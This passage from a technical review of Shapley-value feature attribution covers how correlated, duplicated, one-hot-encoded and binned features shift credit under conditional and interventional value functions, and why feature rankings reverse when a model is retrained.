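Chen and colleagues show the effect on real data, using a linear model trained on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not include body mass index (BMI), so BMI's interventional credit was zero. When they added BMI as a fifth player under the conditional value function, it received credit and the other features' credits shrank, even though the model had not changed. The choice of players, which Kumar and colleagues questioned for exact copies, therefore also matters for features that are only correlated.

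### Inputs that could not occur

The interventional value function avoids this problem, but it runs the model on impossible inputs. If a table records height in both centimetres and inches, the calculation may pair 190 centimetres with 63 inches, and the model's output for that input may be meaningless.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that correlated features can make KernelSHAP's explanations very wrong. KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method for estimating Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. In one simulation, they used a linear model with three equally correlated normal features and varied the correlation from 0 to 0.98. KernelSHAP was less accurate than all of their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

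The simulation can't show which value function is better, because Aas and colleagues define the true Shapley values as the conditional ones. In the published version of the paper, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) state that KernelSHAP produces interventional values. The measured error is therefore largely the gap between conditional and interventional values, which grows with r by the formula above. A linear model also behaves the same way on impossible inputs as on real ones, so this test reveals little about the harm such inputs do.

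Frye and colleagues provide better evidence, because they can check the explanations against the process that generated the data. They created 10,000 points, each with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest model learned to identify these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features, because they make the point unusual.

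The interventional explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations did worse because their calculation combines readings of 0 from one point with readings of 1 from another. This creates artificial outliers, which the model flags even when none of the five unusual features is known.

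The same problem can affect global scores. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, were younger or older than the median age. The inputs included four weights and three lengths, all closely correlated. Each feature's global score was meant to be its share of the model's accuracy, but the interventional value function gave one feature a strongly negative score. The conditional value function gave very different scores.

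The conditional value function has its own practical difficulty because it requires an estimate of how the unknown features depend on the known ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that with d features there are 2^d coalitions to consider. Aas and colleagues tried several estimators. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, while another averages over training rows whose known features are close to those of the case being explained. The averaging method worked well with up to about three known features, but the normal model did better with more. The credits therefore also depend on a model of the data, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

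### Auditing a model for sex discrimination

Supporters of the conditional and interventional value functions each claim that theirs is better at exposing discrimination. In Merrick and Taly's example, the model recommends applicants solely because they are men, yet the conditional value function gives half of the credit to lifting ability. An auditor could conclude that the model considers sex and skill equally. The interventional value function correctly identifies the bias, giving 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting ability.

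Frye and colleagues present the opposite case. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The altered network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. The interventional credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits for the two networks were similar. An auditor who relied on interventional credits would conclude that the alteration had removed the influence of sex, even though it had barely changed the predictions.

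Kumar and colleagues describe a more deliberate way to deceive an auditor. Earlier researchers built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair.

Interventional credits show whether the model uses the sex column, and conditional credits show whether its predictions carry information about sex. Conditional credit for sex doesn't establish discrimination by itself. Sex would get some conditional credit even in a model that used only hours worked, if men and women worked different hours on average. An auditor who sees conditional credit for sex but no interventional credit knows that the information reaches the predictions through other columns, but still has to find out which ones and whether their use is justified.

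### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, argue that the choice depends on the application. An explanation can be true to the model, showing how the model responds to its inputs, or true to the data, showing which features carry information about the outcome. They test each option on an example.

In the first example, rejected loan applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly inevitable, because in this kind of model, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly b(x − mean), the feature's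 interventional credit. The test shows that interventional credits measure the effect of changing one input, but it doesn't show that this is the right thing to measure.

The second example is a search for genes that affect a patient's response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to select a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it could credit a gene that the Lasso ignored if that gene was correlated with one the model used. This test is fairer than the loan test because its design did not guarantee that either ranking would do better. However, the conditional ranking also credits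 genes that are merely correlated with the real causes.

Frye and colleagues explain why conditional credits can reveal facts about the data. As a model approaches the true probability of the outcome, the conditional value of a set of features approaches the best possible prediction from that set. They checked this with survey data, predicting whether people had taken LSD from which of ten other drugs they had taken. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and used its accuracy as the subset's value. The resulting credits agreed with the conditional credits of a single random forest trained on all ten features.

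Kumar and colleagues are less willing to let the application decide which value function to use. They call the choice a "catch-22", because the conditional value function requires extra modelling and a debatable choice of players, while the interventional one depends on how the model behaves where it has learned little. Chen and colleagues reply that each approach is meaningful in its proper context. They seem right that the two value functions answer different questions, but this removes neither difficulty. For example, the outlier explanations in Frye and colleagues' experiment are no more accurate when the goal is to explain the model.

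Recent work has not reached a consensus on which value function to use. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional one for debugging a model and the conditional one for measuring predictive importance. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the conditional value function but acknowledges the argument that unused features should receive zero credit.

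The interventional approach may produce explanations that are easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), human analysts assessed several kinds of Shapley explanation and rated a variant of this approach as the clearest. The variant draws every unknown feature separately, so it also ignores correlations among the unknown features. It creates even more impossible inputs than the usual version, so the explanations analysts find clearest are not necessarily the most reliable.

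### What the software computes

Most users don't choose a value function, so the software's default often determines whether duplicates share credit. KernelSHAP is defined with the conditional value function but computes the interventional one. TreeSHAP, a faster method for models built from decision trees, has two modes. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the interventional mode by default. That mode needs a set of background rows to draw the unknown values from, so if nobody supplied any, the other mode may have run.

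When a tree splits on an unknown feature, TreeSHAP's other mode, called path-dependent, follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Kumar and colleagues class it as a conditional method but note that it can't credit a feature that appears in none of the trees. In the LSD experiment, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's credits roughly followed the interventional ones, with more credit for the most predictive feature, since trees tend to split on it first. An analyst who wants correlated features to share credit therefore can't rely on the path-dependent mode.

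The R package shapr, which Aas and colleagues developed, estimates the conditional value function directly. To compare it with the other tools, suppose B and C are exact copies and a forest contains 100 trees, each with a single split. Ninety trees split on B and ten on C, all at the same threshold and with the same outputs.

| Tool | Value function computed | Credit to a copy the model ignores | Shares of B and C in the forest |
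|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Interventional | 0, apart from sampling error | 90% and 10% |
| TreeSHAP, interventional mode | Interventional | 0 | 90% and 10% |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent mode | Approximation based on the trees' row counts | 0 | 90% and 10% |
| shapr | Conditional, estimated from the data | Same as its twin, apart from estimation error | 50% and 50% |

The entries for shapr describe the values it is designed to estimate, but exact copies of a feature can make those values harder to estimate. The estimator that assumes normally distributed features has to invert the covariance matrix of the known features. That matrix has no inverse when two of the known features are identical, so the calculation requires either adjusting the matrix slightly or removing one of the duplicate columns.

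Users may not know how precise the credits are, even when columns are only nearly identical. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that neither shapr nor xplainfi, a newer package that computes both versions of SAGE, provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional importance scores. A small difference between two near-copies in a conditional ranking may therefore be only estimation error.

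## Why do rankings of near-identical features change when a model is retrained?

When two features are nearly identical, a model can rely on either one, or on almost any mixture of the two, and predict about equally well. The training data hardly determine how the model divides its weight between them, so the division depends on the learning algorithm and on chance, such as which rows it sampled. Because interventional credit follows the weights, retraining can reverse the ranking of the two features while the predictions stay about as good as before.

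### How learning algorithms divide the weight

If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, every linear model whose weights satisfy b₁ + b₂ = 1 makes the same predictions. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to b₁² + b₂², which is smallest when both weights are 1/2, so it splits the weight equally. The Lasso's penalty is proportional to |b₁| + |b₂|, which equals 1 for every split without negative weights, so it does not determine which of these splits the model uses. A Lasso fitting procedure that starts from zero and updates one weight at a time will give all the weight to the column it updates first.

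For features that are correlated but not identical, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim in *The Attribution Impossibility* that the Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation. They offer no experiment to support this, and the claim is too strong. If the outcome is X₁ + X₂ and the correlation is below 1, a Lasso with unlimited data and a moderate penalty keeps both features with equal weights. The Lasso only tends to keep a single feature, most strongly when the features are so similar that sampling noise outweighs the difference between them.

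Ridge regression gives near-identical features similar weights but does not stabilise their order. For two standardised features with correlation r in the sample, a ridge penalty of strength λ multiplies the difference between the least-squares weights by (1 − r)/(1 − r + λ). With r = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the difference shrinks to an eleventh of its size. Its sign stays the same, so the ranking reverses on a new sample exactly when the least-squares ranking does.

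Boosting builds trees in sequence, each fitting the errors left by the earlier ones. If two columns are exact copies, every split scores the same on both, and software with a fixed tie-breaking rule will choose the same column every time. For near-copies, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the feature the model happens to use first gains an advantage in later trees. They tested this with XGBoost, a boosting library, on groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As a single model gained trees, its top feature took a growing share of the group's credit. When they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

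The reason for this advantage is less clear than the effect. A tree that uses feature A removes more of A's signal from the errors than of B's, which should make B more useful to the next tree. In boosted linear models, A's lead does shrink in this way. The measured effect is also smaller than Caraker and colleagues predict. Their formula gives the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as another in its group, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but they measured 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three.

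Random forests train each tree separately on resampled rows and consider a random subset of features at each split, so the features used in one tree don't affect later trees. Caraker and colleagues argue, again without an experiment, that the shares of interchangeable features become equal as the number of trees grows. With two exact copies and 100 single-split trees, each copy gets 50 splits, give or take about 5. With 10,000 trees, each gets 5,000, give or take about 50. The shares are then almost equal, but each copy is still equally likely to rank higher.

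### Two accurate models with opposite rankings

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standardised normal features with a correlation of 0.98, and the outcome is their average plus noise. A model with weights of 0.7 on X₁ and 0.3 on X₂ is then as accurate as one with the weights swapped. Their predictions differ by 0.4(X₁ − X₂), which has a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with about 1 for the predictions themselves. The credits for a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 are as follows.

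| Model | Interventional credit to X₁ and X₂ | Conditional credit to X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂ | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.504 and 0.496 |
| 0.3X₁ + 0.7X₂ | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

Each ranking is correct for its own model. The conditional value function gives near-identical features almost equal attributions, but their order still reverses when the model is retrained. It gives them equal attributions in both models only if the features are exact copies.

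Caraker and colleagues found such reversals in a standard breast cancer dataset of 569 tissue samples with 30 measurements each. They trained 50 XGBoost models and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Two measurements of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Mean area and mean concave points are also highly correlated, at 0.82, but they differ clearly in importance, and their order reversed at a rate of only 2%.

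### The Attribution Impossibility

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns such reversals into a theorem. It is a preprint from May 2026 by three independent researchers, and it names no journal or conference that has accepted it. Each model f gives every feature j a non-negative importance φ_j(f), such as its mean absolute SHAP value. Caraker and colleagues then define three properties of a ranking:

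- It is faithful to f if j ranks above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, one ranks above the other.

"Complete" here rules out ties. It has nothing to do with the efficiency axiom, which some authors call completeness.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, the class of models contains a model f in which j has the larger attribution, φ_j(f) > φ_k(f), and a model f′ in which k does, φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′). Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well. Under this assumption, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to every model.

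The proof takes one such pair of features, j and k. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, j is also above k for f′. But f′ gives k more importance, so a ranking faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same argument applied to f gives a contradiction.

This proof uses none of Shapley's axioms, so it applies to any importance score. The formal definition of the Rashomon property does not require the models to be accurate, so Caraker and colleagues address accuracy with a separate argument. Suppose that swapping j and k leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. If a model gives the two features unequal importance, swapping its two inputs produces a new model with the same expected error but with the two importances swapped. Every good model that ranks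 j above k therefore has an equally good counterpart that ranks k above j.

### Does the theorem say more than that the data cannot settle the order?

The swapping argument doesn't use the correlation between the features, so it also applies to two independent features with equal effects on the outcome. Retraining the model on a new sample can reverse their ranking too. Zero correlation therefore doesn't let such features escape the theorem, although Caraker and colleagues list it as a way to do so.

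Caraker and colleagues show in simulations that correlation can hide real differences between features. They varied the correlation between two features and the difference between their effects on the outcome, then measured how often the ranking reversed.

| Correlation | Equal effects | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
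| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

When two features have equal effects, each is equally likely to rank higher, whatever their correlation. When their effects differ, the order still becomes random if the correlation is high enough. The exact thresholds are doubtful, because the table shows a 48% reversal rate at a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, while another simulation in the same preprint found no reversals at those values.

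Logically, the theorem amounts to little more than the fact that one fixed order cannot match two opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix that compares their result with Arrow's theorem on voting, where they call the attribution version "trivially impossible". They also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that a particular dataset satisfies the assumption.

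The theorem covers some cases in which the data could settle the order. Over the 50 breast cancer models, worst perimeter had an average importance of 0.940 and worst area 0.901. The difference may be real, but individual models still disagreed about the order almost half the time. So one model's ranking is weak evidence of how the next model will rank two similar features, even if enough models together would show a consistent order.

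### How common are reversals?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5 and a reversal rate above 10%. Since one pair is enough for a dataset to count, this doesn't mean that most rankings are unreliable. A dataset of 32,581 LendingClub loans had three correlated pairs, but none of them were unstable, because the features in each pair differed clearly in importance.

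The measured share of unstable pairs also depends on the test cases. In the breast cancer data, 37% of all pairs were unstable when each XGBoost model had its own test set, but only 23% were when all the models shared one. With neural networks trained on the same data, 87% of pairs were unstable.

The top feature may matter more than the full ranking to people who receive an explanation. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five income features, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. For 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection depended on which of 25 retrained models produced the explanation.

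There is less independent evidence. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. It measures the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a neural network, so two runs of the network shared fewer than three of their top five features on average. The study does not separate the effect of correlated features from other causes. It supports the finding that neural networks are less stable, but not the idea that random forests give steadier rankings than boosting.

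### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models independently and averaging their credits. If half of the models favour one near-copy and half favour the other by similar amounts, the two averages are almost equal. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values.

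Most of this procedure seems unnecessary for stability. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues compared the rankings from repeated runs of each method. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.958 for a single tuned model and 0.977 for both DASH and a plain average over 30 models that differed only in their random seeds. DASH made a much larger difference on the breast cancer data, where it raised the average rank correlation from 0.376 to 0.925.

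Averaging attributions across retrained models shrinks the gap between near-copies but does not produce an exact tie. If two features are perfectly interchangeable, either one is equally likely to end up with the higher average. To make the ranking stable, the analyst has to declare a tie and leave such features unordered, for example when the gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero across the models.

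If the features differ slightly, averaging can reveal their order, but it may take many models. For a reversal rate of at most 5%, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the number of models M must satisfy

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the average gap in importance and σ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. Averages over 25 models still reversed at a rate of 30%. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so every average may have used the same ones.

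In the simulations, DASH took 140 seconds and the plain average took 234, while tuning a single model took 44. The larger drawback is that the averaged credits describe a combined model, not the deployed one. By additivity, averaging the signed credits of several models gives the exact credits of a model that outputs their average prediction. Suppose a lender uses the model 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂. Averaging its credits with those of its mirror image, 0.3X₁ + 0.7X₂, gives each feature a credit of 0.5 for the case above, but raising X₁ alone by 1 still changes the lender's prediction by 0.7.

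Caraker and colleagues accept this limit for debugging, where they recommend reporting the deployed model's own SHAP values with a warning that the ranking is unstable. But for loan rejections, they suggest telling applicants that income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main factors. That could mislead an applicant if the model that rejected them depends mostly on one of the two.

In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Deng and Barnard propose selecting a small set of accurate models whose attributions differ. This lets an analyst see disagreement that averaging the attributions would hide.

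Averaging also leaves attribution dilution in place, so near-copies with a large combined credit can still each rank below an unrelated feature.

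## How do one-hot encoding, binning and engineered features change attributions?

Analysts usually transform data before training a model, for example by turning categories into columns of zeros and ones, grouping ages into bands, or calculating ratios and averages from existing columns. These steps can create overlapping columns in a table that had no duplicates.

Converting heights from centimetres to inches doesn't change any feature's Shapley value if the analyst rewrites the model's formula to match. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove this under the conditional value function for any smooth, reversible change to a continuous feature. But retraining on the converted data may produce a different model with different Shapley values. Encodings that add columns or discard detail can change the values even without retraining.

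### One region in three columns

One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with one column per level. A region feature with levels A, B and C becomes three columns, and a person in region A has the values 1, 0 and 0. The columns always add up to 1, so any two determine the third, although no two are copies.

Suppose the three regions are equally common, and a model predicts 3 for people in A and 0 for everyone else. The average prediction is 1, so the credits for a person in A must add up to 2. Because the columns add up to 1, we can subtract the same number from all three weights and add it to the constant without changing any prediction. Here are three ways to write the model, with the credits each gives a person in A.

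| Weights on columns A, B and C | Constant | Interventional credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 7/6, 5/12, 5/12 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 1 | 4/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/6, 5/12, 5/12 |
| 0, −3, −3 | 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 7/6, 5/12, 5/12 |

All three could occur in practice. If the penalty excludes the constant, the Lasso favours the first version and ridge regression the second. The third corresponds to dummy coding, in which the analyst drops one column as redundant, here column A.

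As in any linear model, each interventional credit is the weight times the column's distance from its average, which is 1/3 here. In the last row, all the credit goes to the two regions where the person does not live. The credits differ between versions because the interventional value function combines columns from different people, which creates inputs that place a person in two regions or in none. For someone in both A and B, the three formulas predict 3, 2 and 0.

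The conditional credits depend only on the predictions for real people. Learning that this person is in A raises the expected prediction from 1 to 3. Learning only that the person isn't in B leaves A and C equally likely and raises the expected prediction to 1.5. Column A therefore adds 2 if it comes first, 1.5 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last, for an average of 7/6. The other two columns share the remaining 5/6.

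The conditional credits still depend on which columns are players. If the analyst drops column A altogether, columns B and C receive 1 each.

### Add the credits before taking absolute values

A global ranking by mean absolute credit depends on the coding too. Averaging over the three regions gives the following interventional scores.

| Weights | Column A | Column B | Column C | Total of the column scores | Score of the summed region credit |
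|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 8/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 16/9 | 4/3 |
| 0, −3, −3 | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4/3 |

Suppose income has a global score of 1. With the second set of weights, income ranks above every region column, even though region affects the predictions more. The encoding alone causes this attribution dilution. With the third set, columns B and C rank above income, and column A ranks last.

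We score the region as a whole by adding its three signed credits for each person, taking the absolute value of the sum, and averaging over people. The summed credit is 2 for a person in A and −1 for anyone else, so the score is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3 under every coding. Adding the column scores instead can double this. With the third set of weights, a person in B receives −2 from column B and 1 from column C. These credits sum to −1, but their absolute values sum to 3.

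Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe the same problem with a smoking variable. One-hot encoding gives it a "yes" column and a "no" column. An explanation may then credit a non-smoker's low cancer risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker, or give all the credit to one column.

### When the sum differs from the original credit

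Adding the columns' attributions recovers the region's credit in this example because region is the only feature. With other features in the model, the sum can differ from the credit region would get as a single feature.

Suppose a model predicts 24 for employed people in region A and 0 for everyone else. There are three regions of equal size, and half of the people in each are employed, so the average prediction is 4 and the attributions for an employed person in A must sum to 20. If region is a single column, it receives 12 and employment receives 8. If region is three one-hot columns, the conditional value function gives those columns 11 in total and employment 9. Employment adds more to the prediction once something is known about region, and with three region columns, at least one is more likely to be added before employment. Credit therefore moves to employment, as it did when we copied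 a feature.

The region columns' interventional total depends on the model's formula. If the model uses only column A, that column receives 12, as before. A decision tree might check that column A is 1 and then, unnecessarily, that column B is 0. This tree makes the same predictions for all real people, but the region columns together receive 12.67 and employment receives 7.33.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that adding the encoded columns' interventional credits recovers the credit of the original category. Amoukou and colleagues make the same point about conditional credits. They simulated a linear model whose weights on three continuous features depended on a category. The sum of the encoded columns' credits often had the opposite sign from the category's true credit, and the sign could differ between one-hot and dummy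 coding. The credits of the continuous features also changed.

The effect on real data may be smaller. In an earlier paper, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), the same researchers trained a random forest on four categorical features from a US census dataset. Summing the attributions of the encoded columns, instead of treating the columns as one player, changed the order of the features for 10% of 5,000 people.

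### Grouping ages and merging races

Binning replaces exact values with ranges. Hwang and colleagues tested how binning age and merging racial categories affected SHAP explanations of XGBoost models. They used two datasets from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS) for Virginia. In the first, with 46,144 people and eight features, the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the second, with 25,524 people and 16 features, they predict public health insurance coverage.

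The first set of experiments retrained the model for each representation. On the income data, age received more credit and ranked higher as the number of age bins increased. For people whose most important feature had been age, binning often lowered its rank by three to five places. In some cases, its rank changed by as much as 20 places.

A dataset with eight features has only eight ranks, so the ranking behind the figure of 20 must have counted one-hot columns separately. When many columns have small credits, a modest change in age's credit can move age past many of them.

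For race, Hwang and colleagues kept one category and combined all the others. The average credit for race fell in every version. Separating only White people from everyone else barely reduced the average, but it greatly reduced the share of people for whom race was the most important feature.

A second set of experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to the explainer. For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age's weight fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth, but the explanation still agreed with the model's decision.

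Hwang and colleagues show how a company could make age look unimportant in an audit by choosing how to group ages into ranges. The auditor can query the model and receives prepared data, but cannot see how the company prepared it. The company tries 300 sets of boundaries between the ages of 17 and 94, using earlier results to choose the next set. In most settings, the ranges found this way lowered age's rank more than equal ranges did.

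To limit the distortion, the search had to keep fidelity at least as high as equal ranges would. Fidelity is the share of people whose credits still add up to the model's original decision. When age was binned, fidelity ranged from 88.6% with two bins to 94.7% with six on the income data, and from 94.4% to 97.4% on the insurance data. Merging racial categories kept fidelity at 98% or higher. On the insurance data, combining White and Black people into one category brought the credit for race close to zero.

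A fidelity of 88.6% means that about one person in nine receives an explanation whose credits add up to the wrong decision. An auditor with the original decisions could detect these errors. But high fidelity offers limited reassurance, because it measures only which decision the credits support, and the individual credits can change a great deal without changing that decision.

### Lost information, altered inputs and split credit

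These experiments change attributions for different reasons. A model retrained on age ranges has less information because it cannot distinguish ages within a range. If age receives less credit, the attributions may correctly describe the new model.

With a fixed model, binning alters the input. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, proves this for KernelSHAP. Rounding the ages before KernelSHAP combines the person's values with a background row gives the same result as rounding them afterwards. Writing q for the rounding, x for the person and B for the background rows,

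$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B))$$

Binning ages therefore produces the ordinary explanation of the same model for a person of a different age, compared with a background population whose ages have also changed. In one of Patel's schemes, the oldest of three age groups runs from 44 to 90, and everyone in it counts as 67, so a 45-year-old gets an explanation of the prediction for a 67-year-old.

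Binning can also increase credit. Suppose the ages 25, 45, 55 and 75 are equally common and a linear model adds 0.1 per year of age. The average age is 50, so age receives −2.5 for the 25-year-old and −0.5 for the 45-year-old. If we replace the two younger ages with 35 and the two older ones with 65, age receives −1.5 for both people.

Neither mechanism splits credit. Age was still a single column when its rank fell from first to fifth, and Hwang and colleagues added up the credits of the race columns. Their results show that data preparation affects explanations, but are not evidence of attribution dilution, except perhaps for the changes of up to 20 places.

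Patel measured the effect of altered inputs on 120 test cases, using a random forest trained on 1994 US census data. Grouping age into three bins of equal width changed its credit by a median of 0.0215 on the probability scale, 59 times the median change between repeated runs on unchanged data. It also changed the predicted class for 5.8% of people. The rankings hardly changed in any scheme, with a median correlation of at least 0.979 between the original and new ones.

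These rankings may have been steadier than those in the ACS experiments partly because Patel ranked 12 whole features. The forest received 106 columns, but the one-hot encoding took place inside the model, so KernelSHAP didn't score the columns separately. Patel also removed a column that repeated each person's education level as a number, because it would have split one piece of information between two columns. The models and datasets also differ, so this can't be the whole explanation.

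### Products, ratios and repeated measurements

An engineered feature is one that an analyst calculates from others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of X₃ = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. If x₁ = x₂ = 2, then x₃ = 4. A model that predicts the product can use X₃, multiply X₁ by X₂ itself, or average the two results.

| Formula | Interventional credits to X₁, X₂ and X₃ | Conditional credits |
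|---|---|---|
| X₃ | 0, 0, 4 | 2/3, 2/3, 8/3 |
| X₁X₂ | 2, 2, 0 | 2/3, 2/3, 8/3 |
| (X₁X₂ + X₃)/2 | 1, 1, 2 | 2/3, 2/3, 8/3 |

For the conditional credits, knowing only X₁ or only X₂ leaves the expected product at 0, while knowing X₃ gives it exactly. X₃ therefore receives the full 4 in every ordering except those where it comes last. Without X₃, X₁ and X₂ would receive 2 each. Adding X₃ moves two thirds of their credit to it, even though it adds no information to the table.

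Kumar and colleagues use this example to criticise the interventional value function for creating impossible inputs. Here, these could include a row with x₁ = x₂ = 2 and x₃ = −1.

Ratios create a similar choice. A lender's table may contain debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio equals debt minus income, so a linear model can shift weight among the three columns without changing its predictions. Suppose an applicant has twice the typical debt and half the typical income. Measured in doublings above the typical value, the debt, income and ratio columns equal 1, −1 and 2. If the model uses only the ratio, the ratio gets an interventional credit of 2 and income gets 0. If an equivalent model uses debt minus income instead, debt and income get 1 each. Whether income appears in the explanation therefore depends on which formula the lender fitted.

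Lagged features are past values of the same quantity, such as last month's bank balance and the balance a month earlier. If the balance changes slowly, these columns are nearly identical. But a model may respond to the change between them, with a weight of 1 on the later balance and −1 on the earlier one. For a customer whose balance was 10 above average in both months, the two features then receive credits of 10 and −10. These correctly sum to zero, because the balance history did not move this prediction. Adding their absolute values gives 20, which could make the history look like the main reason for the prediction.

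Repeated measurements of one quantity differ from exact copies because each has its own error. Suppose the outcome is a patient's true blood pressure, and each reading equals that value plus independent noise with the same variance as true blood pressure across patients. With k readings, a linear model can explain k/(k + 1) of the variance in the outcome. By symmetry, each reading receives 1/(k + 1) of that variance. One reading receives 0.5, while four receive 0.2 each and 0.8 together. If the three additional readings were exact copies of the first, the four would receive 0.125 each and 0.5 together. A larger total can thus reflect better information, even though the credit per column falls in both cases.

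### Protected attributes and their proxies

The number of columns matters most in an audit when some columns are proxies for a protected attribute. Earlier, two auditors got different results for Kumar and colleagues' model with a perfect proxy because they counted different columns as players. Such differences can be large. Suppose a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses a neighbourhood code that matches it exactly. The code lowers one applicant's score by 10 points relative to the average, independently of everything else in the model.

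| Audit | Credit to ethnicity | Credit to each proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, one proxy | 0 | −10 |
| Conditional, ethnicity as the only player | −10 | Not a player |
| Conditional, one proxy | −5 | −5 |
| Conditional, nine proxies | −1 | −1 |

All four audits describe the same applicant and the same score. An auditor who investigates only features with credits of at least 2 points in either direction would miss ethnicity in the first and last rows. A company could produce the result in the last row by collecting more location data, without changing the model.

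Adding the credits of ethnicity and all its proxies gives −10 in every row, but the auditor first has to find the proxies. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work that measures the information in a feature by trying to predict it from the others, and an auditor could use the same test here. If the other columns predict ethnicity well, a low credit for ethnicity alone is little evidence of whether the model discriminates. Even the sum changes with the number of proxies if the neighbourhood code interacts with income or other features.

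### Words, tokens and image patches

The columns of a table can serve as players, but anyone explaining a text or image model has to choose how to divide the input into players. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists options for images including superpixels (regions of similar neighbouring pixels), patches and whole objects. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which measures interactions between images and text, divides an image of H × W pixels into HW/s² square patches of side s. A 224 × 224 pixel image therefore has 49 players with 32-pixel patches and 196 with 16-pixel patches.

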